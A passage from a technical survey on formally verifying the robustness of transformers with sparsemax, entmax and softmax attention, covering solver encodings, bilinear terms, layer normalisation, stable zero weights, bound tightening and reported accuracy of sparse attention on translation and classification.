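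A small example shows the effect. Take two positions whose vectors have one coordinate each, t for the first and 0 for the second, and let every query, key and value equal that coordinate. The first position's scores are t² and 0, so its weight on itself is (1 + t²)/2 while |t| < 1, and 1 otherwise. Its output is this weight times the value t:

$$o(t) = \begin{cases} (t + t^3)/2 & |t| < 1 \\ t & |t| \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

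The outer pieces are affine, but the middle piece is a cubic, which no finite number of affine pieces can match. This rules out a MILP, for the same reason as with softmax.

### One layer is piecewise cubic

In any self-attention layer that uses sparsemax, each weight is an affine function of the scores while the support S of its row stays fixed. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, both affine in the input, so the scores and weights are polynomials of degree 2. Multiplying a weight by a value, which is also affine in the input, gives degree 3. The inequalities that determine the support, such as zᵢ > τ_S, are quadratic in the input, so the boundaries between regions with different supports are generally curved.

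Lai, Lim and Liu, in *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline*, prove the corresponding result for attention that applies a ReLU to each score instead of a softmax. They define a spline as a continuous function made of polynomial pieces on regions with polynomial boundaries, and show that multiplying two splines adds their degrees while composing them multiplies their degrees. The scores therefore have degree 1 + 1 = 2, applying the ReLU, which has degree 1, leaves this unchanged, and multiplying by the values raises it to 3. They do not treat sparsemax, but it is also a spline of degree 1, so by their rules sparsemax attention has degree 3 too.

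Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so t layers give a spline of degree up to 3ᵗ, which is 9 for two layers and 729 for six. ReLU feed-forward layers and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) do not raise the degree. A solver gives each score and each product its own variable instead of expanding these polynomials, so every constraint stays linear or quadratic. Verifying a sparsemax transformer is therefore an MIQCP at any depth, but the number of bilinear terms grows with each layer.

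### Which products remain when one token varies

A product with one constant factor is linear, so perturbing fewer tokens leaves the verifier with fewer bilinear terms to handle. Liao and colleagues perturbed only the final token of a ten-token input. Consider the first layer when only token m varies.

When only token m is perturbed, the query in every other row i is constant, so the score zᵢₘ is affine in the perturbed token and the other scores in that row do not change. In row m the query varies but the keys of the other tokens are constant, so zₘₘ, the score of token m with itself, is the only score with two varying factors. The outputs contain more bilinear terms, because every row multiplies its weight on token m by the value of token m, and both vary.

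If queries, keys and values have length d, each head has d bilinear terms for the score zₘₘ and d more for each of the n rows. The network that Liao and colleagues verified had one layer, ten positions and two heads of length 4, so it had 2 × (4 + 10 × 4) = 88 bilinear terms. They report about 700 quadratic constraints, but that total also includes the constraints that encode sparsemax.

All the products reappear in the second layer. Every row of the first layer adds a multiple of the perturbed value to its output, unless its weight on token m is zero throughout the box. All the vectors entering the second layer therefore vary, and so do its queries, keys and values.

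Language models that generate text from left to right are an exception. Their causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. If only the last token varies, the earlier positions stay fixed in every layer, and only the last row has bilinear terms.

| Setting | Bilinear terms in scores, per head | Bilinear terms in outputs, per head | Total for n = 10, d = 4, two heads |
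|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens vary | n²d | n²d | 1,600 |
| One token varies, first layer | d | nd | 88 |
| One token varies, later layers | n²d | n²d | 1,600 |
| Last token varies, causal mask, any layer | d | d | 16 |

### What has to stay constant for a MILP

The verification problem is a true MILP only if every product has a constant factor. Fixing the attention weights achieves this, for example when a program computes them from the tokens' identities and positions, but then sparsemax has no scores to transform.

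Sparsemax attention is piecewise linear when the query varies but the keys and values are constant, because the scores are then affine in the query and the piecewise-linear weights multiply constants. This can occur in encoder–decoder attention, where the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Lai and colleagues note that their version is linear in the query sequence and quadratic in the other. A stack of ReLU layers and sparsemax attention layers that all attend to the same fixed source would be piecewise linear at any depth. A translation decoder does not meet this condition, because it also attends to its own earlier outputs, whose keys and values vary. Holding only the query constant is not enough, because a varying token still changes both its weight and its value.

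A single layer also becomes a MILP if each token can only take values from a finite list, such as a word and its synonyms. Binary variables select the candidates, each score is a sum of products of binaries, and each output is a sum of products of a weight and a binary. Linear constraints can express both kinds of product exactly, but the second layer again multiplies continuous quantities, which these constraints cannot express exactly.

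Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, shows that the query–key product alone is enough to make verification hard. The proof uses one softmax head and two tokens that range over boxes. One token supplies the query, and the values stay constant. The score between the tokens is uᵀQu′, where Q is a fixed matrix and u and u′ are the varying parts of the tokens. Maximising this score over the boxes encodes the maximum-cut problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with the most edges between them. Deciding whether the output can reach a given threshold is therefore NP-hard. The construction also works for sparsemax if the scores stay within 1 of each other, because the sparsemax weight is then (1 + t)/2, which increases with the score difference t as the softmax weight does.

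Ataei computes the worst case of a softmax head with a fixed query to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, for box and ellipsoid input sets. The head's output is a ratio of two sums over the keys. It can reach λ exactly when the sum of e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) can reach zero, where sⱼ is key j's score and hⱼ is the component of its value being verified. Each term depends on only one token, so the algorithm maximises the terms separately and searches for the largest λ the output can reach. Exponentials therefore do not make a single head hard to verify, and sparsemax has no advantage there. But the algorithm assumes that the tokens vary independently, which fails from the second layer onwards. A complete verifier for a deeper network has to represent the layers together, and a map without exponentials helps with that.

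### How a solver handles a product

Suppose that a solver has to represent w = p·v, where the weight p lies between l_p and u_p and the value v lies between l_v and u_v. Neither p − l_p nor v − l_v can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Expanding that product gives a linear lower bound on w. The other three pairs of bounds give one more lower bound and two upper bounds:

$$\begin{aligned} w &\ge l_v\,p + l_p\,v - l_p l_v, & w &\ge u_v\,p + u_p\,v - u_p u_v, \\ w &\le u_v\,p + l_p\,v - l_p u_v, & w &\le l_v\,p + u_p\,v - u_p l_v \end{aligned}$$

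These four inequalities form the McCormick envelope, the tightest convex relaxation of a single product over a box. For a weight p in [0.5, 0.9] and a value v in [−1, 1], they become w ≥ −p + 0.5v + 0.5, w ≥ p + 0.9v − 0.9, w ≤ p + 0.5v − 0.5 and w ≤ −p + 0.9v + 0.9. The error is largest at the centre of the box, where p = 0.7 and v = 0. The true product there is 0, and the envelope allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. In general, the largest error is the product of the two half-widths, here 0.2 × 1. The envelope is exact wherever p or v equals one of its bounds.

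Verifiers that propagate linear bounds use the same inequalities, but keep only one lower and one upper bound per product. Huang and colleagues show that each inequality has an average error equal to the product of the half-widths, and that any weighted average of the two lower bounds (or of the two upper bounds) has the same average error. They choose the weights to suit the property under test, and this let them verify 85% of the instances that existing methods could not. A linear program enforces all four inequalities at once, so it doesn't need to choose weights. In the example, using both lower bounds instead of one reduces the average gap between the lower bound and the product from 0.2 to about 0.07.

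The envelope can still be loose when several products share a factor. Suppose two positions have weights p and 1 − p and the same value v. The output is v whatever p is, but with separate envelopes the relaxation allows any output between −0.4 and 0.4 at the centre of the same box. Ataei proves more generally that relaxations that treat one operation at a time add up the separate maxima of the second-order terms, whereas the exact network has a single joint maximum.

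Errors in the scores can also change which positions receive weight. If the queries and keys have 64 coordinates, each with a half-width of 0.5, the errors in the 64 products add up to 16, and dividing by √64 leaves an error of 2 in the score. A gap of 1 between the top two scores is enough for sparsemax to put all the weight on one position.

A solver reduces these errors by spatial branching, which splits the range of a continuous variable and builds a new envelope on each part. Splitting the range of v at 0 makes the envelope exact at the former centre and halves the largest error, from 0.2 to 0.1. Splitting the range of p at 0.7 as well reduces it to 0.05. Splitting a weight's range helps with many products, because the weight multiplies every coordinate of the value. In the network with 88 bilinear terms, every term has one of 20 weights or 8 query coordinates as a factor, so the solver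 can branch on those 28 variables alone.

As with the squares in 1.5-entmax, splitting shrinks the error but never removes it, so MIQCP verification is exact only up to the solver's tolerance. If the network is robust by a positive margin, finitely many splits are enough to prove it in exact arithmetic. The search may continue forever only when the worst-case margin is exactly zero.

Spatial branching also works for exponentials, so general nonlinear solvers can handle softmax attention in the same way. Sparsemax reduces the number of curved constraints but does not eliminate them. Liao and colleagues tested only sparsemax transformers and ReLU networks, so their timings do not show how much time this reduction saves.

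### Layer normalisation

Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector, typically before every attention and feed-forward block. For a vector x with D coordinates, mean μ and variance σ², the output is

$$\text{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b_i$$

where g and b are learned and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division and the square root take this function outside the framework of Lai and colleagues, so their degree count holds only without it.

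Quadratic constraints can express layer normalisation. The encoding uses a variable s ≥ 0 with s² = σ² + ε, and variables yᵢ with s·yᵢ = xᵢ − μ. Verifying a sparsemax transformer with layer normalisation is therefore still an MIQCP, but each normalisation adds D bilinear terms per token, even in networks whose attention has none.

Bounding the outputs is harder. For the vector (a, −a), the mean is 0 and the variance is a², so the first output before the gain and bias is a/√(a² + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁵, this rises from −0.95 at a = −0.01 to 0.95 at a = 0.01, with a slope of about 316 at a = 0. If a ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a limit of about 32, although the true output never exceeds 1. Loose bounds like this enlarge the score boxes and big-M constants in every later layer. For a vector of length D, the solver can add the constraint |yᵢ| ≤ √(D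 − 1) on each output yᵢ before the gain and bias. This always holds because the yᵢ average to zero and their squares average at most 1. For GPT-2 small, where D = 768, the bound is about 28.

Liao and colleagues avoid the division by training with a linear variant, which subtracts the mean and applies the learned gain and bias:

$$\text{LN}(x)_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu) + b_i$$

This function is affine, so it adds no binary variables or products. However, it no longer controls the scale of the vectors, which was the purpose of the division.

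Signed L1 BandNorm, from *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, limits the scale without dividing. It subtracts the mean and splits the result into positive and negative parts. It then adjusts each part's total size by a projection or a bounded increase, recombines the parts, subtracts the mean again and applies a learned gain and bias. Every step is piecewise linear, so binary variables can represent it exactly.

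For BandNorm, the verifier in that work checked whether the entire perturbation box stayed on the affine piece containing the original point, and returned "unknown" if not. It did not use binary variables to encode the other pieces. In one retrained model, it returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs on each of two tasks, even at a perturbation of 0.001, although no perturbation changed a decision. Encoding all the pieces could have settled these cases, but would have given the solver more branches to search.

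Developers can also remove layer normalisation after training. They replace the standard deviation in the denominator with a constant, which makes the layer affine, and fine-tune the network so that it adapts. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports doing this for every GPT-2 size from Small to XL. Removing all the layers at once destabilises training, so the procedure removes them one after another, with an extra loss term that keeps the standard deviations similar across positions. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* applies the method to a sparsemax model the size of GPT-2 Small. All 25 of its normalisation layers were affine after 3,400 of 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and matrix multiplication then merged them into neighbouring layers. Loss increased slightly.

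In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), a gate shared by all layers gradually switches normalisation off. One version keeps only the final normalisation layer, which fixes the scale of the output. Keeping that layer adds little work for the verifier if the prediction comes from a single position. Dividing all outputs by the same positive number does not change which class scores highest, so the verifier can ignore the division if neither the normalisation nor the output layer adds a bias. If either does, the verifier needs one extra variable for the standard deviation and one quadratic constraint to define it.

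Removing normalisation does not affect the products in attention. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* found that direct encodings of GPT-2-scale circuits were still intractable because of the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values.

### Solver classes and decidability

Tarski proved that polynomial constraints over the real numbers are decidable, so every robustness query about a sparsemax or 1.5-entmax transformer can be decided in finite time, even with bilinear terms and standard layer normalisation. Known general procedures scale badly with the number of variables, so verifiers use numerical spatial branching instead.

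Verification with softmax is connected to Tarski's open problem of whether the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is decidable. Isac and colleagues tie that problem to sigmoid and related networks by combining several smooth activation functions to recover multiplication and the logarithm. This step is simpler in a constraint language with both softmax and products of variables. For scores t and 0, the softmax weight p on t satisfies eᵗ(1 − p) = p, so the language can express the exponential directly. A procedure that decided every formula in the language would therefore also decide the theory in Tarski's problem. Queries from actual transformers may be easier, and Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

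The table assumes ReLU feed-forward layers and affine or piecewise-linear normalisation. Standard layer normalisation would turn the MILP into an MIQCP. GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2, has no exact polynomial encoding, so even a sparsemax model that used it would need a mixed-integer nonlinear program (MINLP), which allows general nonlinear functions such as exponentials, rather than an MIQCP.

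| Attention map | Products of two varying quantities | Smallest solver class | Decidability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | MINLP | unknown in general; decidable if the reals with the exponential function are |
| Softmax | yes | MINLP | unknown; deciding all formulas with softmax and products would solve Tarski's problem |
| 1.5-entmax | no | MIQCP | decidable |
| 1.5-entmax | yes | MIQCP | decidable |
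| Sparsemax | no | MILP | decidable, NP-complete |
| Sparsemax | yes | MIQCP | decidable, NP-hard |

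## What zero attention weights save a verifier

When sparsemax gives a position zero weight, that position has no influence on the attention output for that input. A verifier has to cover every input within the perturbation radius, so a zero at one input helps a proof only if the weight stays at zero for all the others. For example, the scores (1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.5) give the third position a weight of 0. If each score can change by up to 0.2, the scores can become (1.0, 0.6, 0.5, −0.7), which give the third position a weight of 0.13.

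A position is stable if its weight is provably zero, or provably positive, for every score vector in the box. Stable positions need no binary variable in the mixed-integer encoding, and those with zero weight also remove some of the bilinear terms.

### The range of each weight

The big-M constraint on a weight already uses its largest possible value, which occurs where the position's own score is at its upper bound and all the others are at their lower bounds. The smallest value occurs at the opposite corner because, as the signs of the Jacobian's entries show, raising a score never lowers its own weight or increases any other. If score i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the two extremes are

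$$p_i^{\min} = \text{sparsemax}_i(u_1, \dots, l_i, \dots, u_K), \qquad p_i^{\max} = \text{sparsemax}_i(l_1, \dots, u_i, \dots, l_K)$$

Both corners belong to the box, so no narrower interval is valid. Liao and colleagues found that these intervals were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial interval from 0 to 1.

The Jacobian of α-entmax has the same signs for every α from 1 upwards, so the same two corners give exact intervals for the whole family. For softmax they lead to a closed formula, which Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, use as a starting point for tighter bounds:

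$$p_i^{\min} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{u_j - l_i}}, \qquad p_i^{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{l_j - u_i}}$$

The table gives both sets of intervals for a box that reaches 0.2 in each direction from the worked vector.

| Position | Scores allowed | Sparsemax weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.39 |
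| 3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.7 to −0.3 | 0 | 0.06 to 0.12 |

The softmax intervals for the first two positions are less than half as wide as the sparsemax intervals, because softmax is less steep. Sparsemax has the advantage in the fourth row, where its weight is constant.

### A test for stable positions

A position belongs to the support exactly when the amounts by which other scores exceed its own add up to less than 1. Evaluating that total at the two corners gives two tests that need no sorting:

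$$\text{always zero:} \;\; \sum_{j \ne i} \max(l_j - u_i, 0) \ge 1 \qquad\quad \text{never below the threshold:} \;\; \sum_{j \ne i} \max(u_j - l_i, 0) \le 1$$

If the total in the right-hand test is exactly 1, the weight is zero at that corner, but the formula pᵢ = zᵢ − τ still holds, so the position needs no binary variable. If a position fails both tests, some score vectors in the box give it zero weight and others give it positive weight, so the encoding has to keep its binary variable.

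One threshold calculation finds every position in an attention row whose weight is zero throughout the box. These are exactly the positions whose upper bounds are no higher than the threshold computed from all the lower bounds in the row. This works because if a position has zero weight at its upper bound, lowering its score leaves the threshold unchanged.

This comparison can also rule out many positions at once. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) uses it to speed up text generation with entmax. The system groups the stored keys of earlier tokens into pages and records the smallest and largest value of each key coordinate in a page. For a known query, these limits give an upper bound on every score in the page. If the bound does not exceed a lower estimate of the threshold, the system can skip the page, and Duarte et al. prove that this rule never discards a token in the support.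 A verifier would need a bound that covers every permitted query. It can get one by taking the largest of the four products of query and key endpoints in each coordinate.

The tests are exact for a score box, where each score varies independently, but the scores in a row share a query and do not. Suppose that queries and keys have one coordinate, the keys are 1.2, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, and the query q lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The box then allows a first score as low as 0.96, a second as low as 0.64 and a third as high as 0.36. The excesses over the third score add up to only 0.88, less than the 1 that sparsemax requires for a zero weight, so the test cannot rule out position 3. Because the scores share q, the excesses are actually 0.9q and 0.5q, which add up to at least 1.12, so the weight is always zero. Bounding the differences between scores directly, as Wei and colleagues suggest for softmax,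 proves this without a binary variable.

### The worked vector at growing radii

For the worked vector, the tests give the following counts as the score box grows.

| Radius of the box | Unsettled positions | Binary variables |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | none | 0 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.275 | 3 | 1 |
| above 0.275, up to 0.5 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.575 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| above 0.575 | all | 4 |

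At radius 0.1, the third score can rise to 0.4 while the first two fall to 1.1 and 0.7. The gaps are then 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1, exactly the total needed to keep the third weight at zero. The support is therefore {1, 2} throughout the box, and sparsemax is a single affine map, with the first weight ranging from 0.6 to 0.8. Because the total only just meets the threshold, a verifier that rounds its arithmetic should require slightly more than 1 before dropping the binary variable.

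At radius 0.2, the smallest total for the third position falls to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so that position can enter the support. The second position stays in the support because the first score can exceed the second by at most 0.8 and the third score never exceeds the second. Only position 3 needs a binary variable, with big-M constants of 0.13 above the threshold and 0.6 below it. Sparsemax now has two affine pieces on the box, one for the support {1, 2} and one for {1, 2, 3}, and the first weight lies in [0.5, 0.9].

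Lower values of α make zeros less stable. For 1.5-entmax, the total in the left-hand test becomes the sum of the squares of max(lⱼ − uᵢ, 0)/2. The fourth position's weight is also zero under 1.5-entmax, but it stays zero only up to a radius of about 0.086, compared with 0.5 under sparsemax.

### The products that disappear

Each position j adds pⱼvⱼ to a row's output, which takes d products when values have length d. If pⱼ is zero throughout the box, the verifier can omit these products. It can also omit the score zⱼ and the d products of query and key entries that compute it, because zⱼ affects the row only if it exceeds the threshold, and the bounds have already ruled that out. The key and value of token j stay in the problem only if another row still attends to that token.

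The remaining products can shrink further because the weights sum to 1. With two positions left, the output is

$$p_1 v_1 + (1 - p_1)\, v_2 = v_2 + p_1 (v_1 - v_2)$$

which has d products instead of 2d. The weight p₁ depends only on z₁ − z₂, the dot product of the query with the difference between the two keys (divided by √d), so the scores also need only d products. If m positions are not fixed at zero, the row has 2(m − 1)d bilinear terms. This form also removes some of the looseness in McCormick envelopes. When the two values are equal, v₁ − v₂ is zero and the relaxation is exact.

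For one layer with ten positions and two heads of length 4, with all tokens varying, the counts are as follows.

| Positions per row not fixed at zero | Bilinear terms in the layer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 320 |
| 2 | 160 |
| 1 | 0 |

In the last line, one position has weight 1 everywhere in the box, so each row copies a value and the attention layer is affine. This happens when the lower bound of one score exceeds the upper bound of every other score by at least 1.

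Ataei computes the same quantity for softmax heads, as the smallest lead that one key keeps over all the others. In softmax, a lead limits the other weights but doesn't make them zero. With ten positions and a lead of exactly 1, the other nine can together still hold 77% of the weight. A softmax verifier can drop positions with small weights, but it must then account for the error. Duarte and colleagues prove that if the dropped positions hold a total weight δ and no value vector is longer than B, dropping them and rescaling the rest changes the output by at most 2Bδ. Adding this error bound keeps a proof sound, but the method is no longer complete.

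### Where the savings run out

Score boxes widen quickly because the variations in the query–key products add up. If every coordinate of a query and a key is 1 and can vary by ±0.1, the score can vary by about ±0.4 with four coordinates and about ±1.6 with 64. For the worked vector, a radius of 0.4 leaves two positions unsettled, and a radius of 1.6 leaves all four unsettled. Interval arithmetic overstates the true variation because it lets every coordinate take its worst value at once. Better bounds on the scores reduce this overstatement. But in a deep network, the outputs of unsettled rows feed the next layer's queries and keys, where wide ranges are multiplied together again.

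Rows that spread attention evenly are particularly sensitive to perturbation. If all K scores are equal, no position can be fixed at zero, and each is guaranteed to stay in the support only while the radius is at most 1/(2(K − 1)). That limit is 0.056 for 10 positions and about 0.005 for 100. Above it, any position may be in or out of the support. With 20 equal scores and a radius of 0.1, any set of five or more positions can be the support, which leaves 1,042,380 of the 1,048,575 nonempty sets.

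The worst case remains exponential because each unsettled position can double the number of cases, and no bounding method can settle a position whose weight is zero for some allowed inputs and positive for others. Even with every position settled, the query–key products alone can make the problem NP-hard.

### Support sizes in trained models

Evidence on how many positions sparse attention uses comes from running trained models on particular inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* reports that sparsemax gave nonzero weight to a mean of 1.33 positions per row in a model of about 8,000 parameters that closes quotation marks and brackets. With softmax the mean would have been 3.5, presumably the average number of positions visible to a row, since softmax gives every visible position nonzero weight. Because each row must give weight to at least one position, a mean of 1.33 implies that at least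 two thirds of the rows put all their weight on a single position.

Correia and colleagues counted the positions that attention heads in translation models gave positive weight, averaged over validation sentences. With α fixed at 1.5, heads tended to be sparse in all three kinds of attention. When the model learned α for each head, a large group of heads gave every position some weight. The remaining encoder heads tended to be extremely sparse, while the remaining decoder heads varied more in density. They speculate that a decoder loses too much by ignoring words, because it sees only the earlier part of a sentence. A verifier has no zeros to exploit in the fully dense heads.

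Duarte and colleagues tested a billion-parameter language model, trained with entmax on up to 32,000 tokens, on finding a passkey hidden in a long text. In some cases retrieval stayed perfect when attention read less than 0.1% of the stored tokens. Evidently few tokens mattered, but this is only indirect evidence that the support is small, because skipping tokens with tiny nonzero weights may not change the answer.

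All of these measurements describe single inputs, not boxes. A one-hot row whose top score leads by 1.01 stays one-hot only up to a score radius of 0.005, whereas a lead of 3 allows a radius of 1, but the support count is the same in both cases. A verifier needs the distribution of the totals in the two stability tests, which none of these works reports.

### The tightest softmax bound from a score box

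Softmax has no stable zeros, but a verifier can still bound its effect precisely. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi start from a verifier that has summarised everything outside the attention weights as fixed coefficients c, one per position. Each coefficient is a lower bound on how much a unit of weight on that position contributes to the margin between the correct class and another class. The verifier needs the minimum of the weighted average of these coefficients over the score box. With yⱼ for the exponential of score j, this average is

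$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}$$

If only one score varies, the average has the form (cᵢyᵢ + A)/(yᵢ + D), where A and D are constants. Its derivative has the sign of cᵢD − A, which does not depend on yᵢ, so the average is monotonic in yᵢ and is smallest at an endpoint. The minimum over the box therefore occurs at a corner.

A box has 2^K corners, but only K + 1 of them need checking to find the minimum. Let ρ be the minimum value. A position with a coefficient below ρ pulls the average down, so its score should be as high as possible, and a position with a coefficient above ρ should have its score as low as possible. Some minimum therefore has the scores for the m smallest coefficients at their upper bounds and the rest at their lower bounds, for some m from 0 to K. Sorting the coefficients and keeping running totals makes these candidates fast to check.

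For the worked vector with radius 0.2 and coefficients (1, 0, −1, 2), the ascending order is positions 3, 2, 1, 4.

| Positions at their upper bounds | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 0.424 |
| 3 | 0.309 |
| 3, 2 | 0.272 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.381 |
| all | 0.424 |

The exact minimum is 0.272. Using only the separate softmax intervals in the earlier table and the condition that the weights sum to 1 gives a lower bound of 0.212. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no valid method using only the coefficients and score intervals can return a tighter lower bound than theirs.

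They call this calculation Vertex-Softmax and built it into CROWN, a widely used method that propagates linear bounds through a network. On small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with a pixel perturbation of 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could prove robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8% with 16 image patches, and from 46.5% to 92.5% with 49. With all ten digits, the share rose less, from 3.3% to 12.9% at a perturbation of 0.02. On clothing images, with a feed-forward layer after attention, combining the two bounds raised the proven share of all test images from 5.6% to 14.0% at the same perturbation. The model classified 70.8% of those images correctly.

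Vertex-Softmax was also competitive with slower searches. On 24 small attention problems, it proved 62.5% in about 0.03 seconds each, while a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of ten minutes per problem proved 50%. But α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds, did better on a residual block with several heads at a perturbation of 0.03, proving 41.0% compared with 33.7%. On synthetic rows, Vertex-Softmax gave a better average bound than the convex bounds of Wei and colleagues at every length from 4 to 128 positions, but neither method proved any case with 32 positions or more, which shows the limits of improving the softmax bound alone.

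The method is still loose because the score box leaves out correlations between scores, and the fixed coefficients leave out the link between a token's score and its value. It also finds the worst case for each row separately, even though the rows may not share a worst-case input, and later non-linear layers need their own relaxations. In a diagnostic test on one tiny attention row, value bounds caused 0.157 of the remaining 0.205 gap. With two rows and a residual connection, treating rows separately caused 0.151 of the 0.379 gap. Vertex-Softmax cannot remove any of this slack, and splitting the input region into smaller boxes reduces it without eliminating it.

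Ataei classifies interval bounds on attention as first-order accurate, meaning their error shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation. The output's true range also shrinks in proportion, so the bound overestimates by a roughly fixed fraction however small the box is. His own relaxation, which keeps scores and values together, has an error that shrinks with the square of the perturbation. On every head of GPT-2 small, it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

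### A counterpart for sparsemax

There appears to be no published equivalent of Vertex-Softmax for sparsemax, and checking only the corners of the score ranges would not give a valid bound. Take scores (t, 0, 0.5) with t between 0 and 1, and coefficients (0, 3, −1). The weighted average is −0.167 at t = 0 and −0.25 at t = 1, but at t = 0.5 the weights are (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the average is −0.5. A verifier that checked only the endpoints would wrongly report −0.25 as a lower bound.

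The corner argument fails under sparsemax because the support changes. The slope of the average with respect to a supported score is that position's coefficient minus the mean coefficient over the support. Here the slope is −2/3 while all three positions are supported. When the second position drops out, the mean falls from 2/3 to −1/2 and the slope becomes positive. Under softmax, raising one score leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged, so the slope cannot change sign this way.

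An exact method is still possible. For a fixed threshold τ, each weight can take any value between max(lᵢ − τ, 0) and max(uᵢ − τ, 0), subject only to the weights summing to 1. A verifier can minimise the weighted average by giving every position its smallest weight, then distributing the remaining weight in ascending order of coefficient, filling each position to its maximum before moving to the next. Positions with low coefficients end up at their upper score bounds and those with high coefficients at their lower bounds, with at most one position in between.

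This reduces the search to one variable at a time. For each choice of the in-between position, the average is piecewise linear in that position's score, so its minimum lies at an endpoint or where the support changes. Each choice gives at most K + 2 such points, so there are about K² candidates in total, compared with K + 1 for softmax. In the example, the in-between position is the first, and the support changes at t = 0.5.

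For the worked vector with radius 0.2 and coefficients (1, 0, −1, 2), the exact sparsemax minimum is 0.5, whereas the separate weight intervals allow values as low as 0.37. Like Vertex-Softmax, the exact calculation uses only the score box, so it ignores the same correlations. A complete verifier can use it to discard branches early but doesn't need it, because the full encoding keeps every score connected to the input.

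## Accuracy in translation, classification and language modelling

The exact encoding of sparsemax is of little use if sparsemax makes models much less accurate. Researchers have tested sparse attention on many tasks, but mostly at α = 1.5, which has no linear encoding. Results at α = 1.5 are weak evidence about sparsemax (α = 2), which sets more weights to zero and has a coarser gradient during training.

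### Recurrent networks

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a recurrent network on a corpus of 570,000 sentence pairs. The network reads a sentence word by word and updates an internal state, and attention averages the states for the words of the first sentence.

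| Attention | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| A separate sigmoid per word | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax | 82.86 | 82.08 |
| Sparsemax | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax scores 0.12 points higher than softmax on the test set and 0.34 points lower on the development set. Each set has about 10,000 pairs, so chance can produce differences this small. The task also makes little use of attention, because the network computes only one row of attention weights per sentence pair.

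The same paper reports results on multi-label classification, where an item can have several correct labels. The models were linear classifiers without attention, and sparsemax replaced softmax in the output layer and the training loss. Across five datasets and two versions of the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), sparsemax had the best result in four of ten comparisons, while softmax and independent logistic classifiers each had the best result in three.

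Peters and colleagues varied the attention map and the output layer separately, again in a recurrent network. They tested it on inflection, in which a model given "draw" and the tags for past participle, for example, must spell out "drawn". The table gives the percentage of exactly correct words, averaged over three training runs and 86 languages, each with about 10,000 training examples.

| Output layer and loss | Softmax attention | 1.5-entmax attention | Sparsemax attention |
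|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 93.15 | 92.32 | 90.98 |
| 1.5-entmax | 94.36 | 94.44 | 94.05 |
| Sparsemax | 94.59 | 94.47 | 94.32 |

With a softmax output layer, sparsemax attention lowers accuracy from 93.15% to 90.98% and produces about a third more errors. With either sparse output layer, it lowers accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Peters and colleagues conclude that the choice of attention matters less than the choice of loss, but they do not explain the larger drop with softmax output. That drop did not recur with only about 1,000 examples per language, where the model with softmax output scored 83.13% with sparsemax attention and 82.55% with softmax attention.

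Every entmax map gives the largest weight to the highest score, so a verifier that only needs the predicted class can ignore the output map, as it does with softmax. A model with sparsemax attention could therefore be trained with an entmax loss to protect its accuracy, without adding constraints to the verification problem. On inflection, this would have recovered all the lost accuracy, since sparsemax attention with a sparsemax loss scores higher than softmax attention with a softmax loss. Most language models are trained with a softmax output, however, so with sparsemax attention they would use the combination that did worst here.

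Peters and colleagues also trained recurrent translation models, using the same α for attention and loss. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap of word sequences between a model's translation and a human one. The 1.5-entmax models had the best score in all six directions tested, which include these four:

| Direction | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
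| English to German | 21.86 | 22.42 | 20.82 |
| English to Japanese | 25.21 | 26.00 | 23.84 |
| Romanian to English | 29.12 | 30.15 | 29.20 |
| English to Romanian | 28.12 | 28.84 | 28.03 |

Sparsemax trails softmax by 1.0 and 1.4 points in the first two directions and is within 0.1 in the other two. A separate sweep by Peters and colleagues on German-to-English translation suggests that the sparsemax loss lowered accuracy more than the sparsemax attention did, at least for that language pair. When they kept the loss at α = 1.5, sparser attention slightly improved accuracy. When they kept the attention at 1.5 and varied the loss, accuracy peaked near α = 1.33 and fell for larger values. On average, a German-to-English sparsemax model gave weight to 3.75 source positions per output word, compared with 5.55 for 1.5-entmax and 24.25 for softmax.

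### Translation with transformers

A recurrent translator uses attention once per output word, but a transformer uses it in every layer, so any accuracy lost by replacing softmax could compound. Correia and colleagues replaced softmax in every head of a standard translation transformer, either with 1.5-entmax or with α-entmax, learning a separate α for each head.

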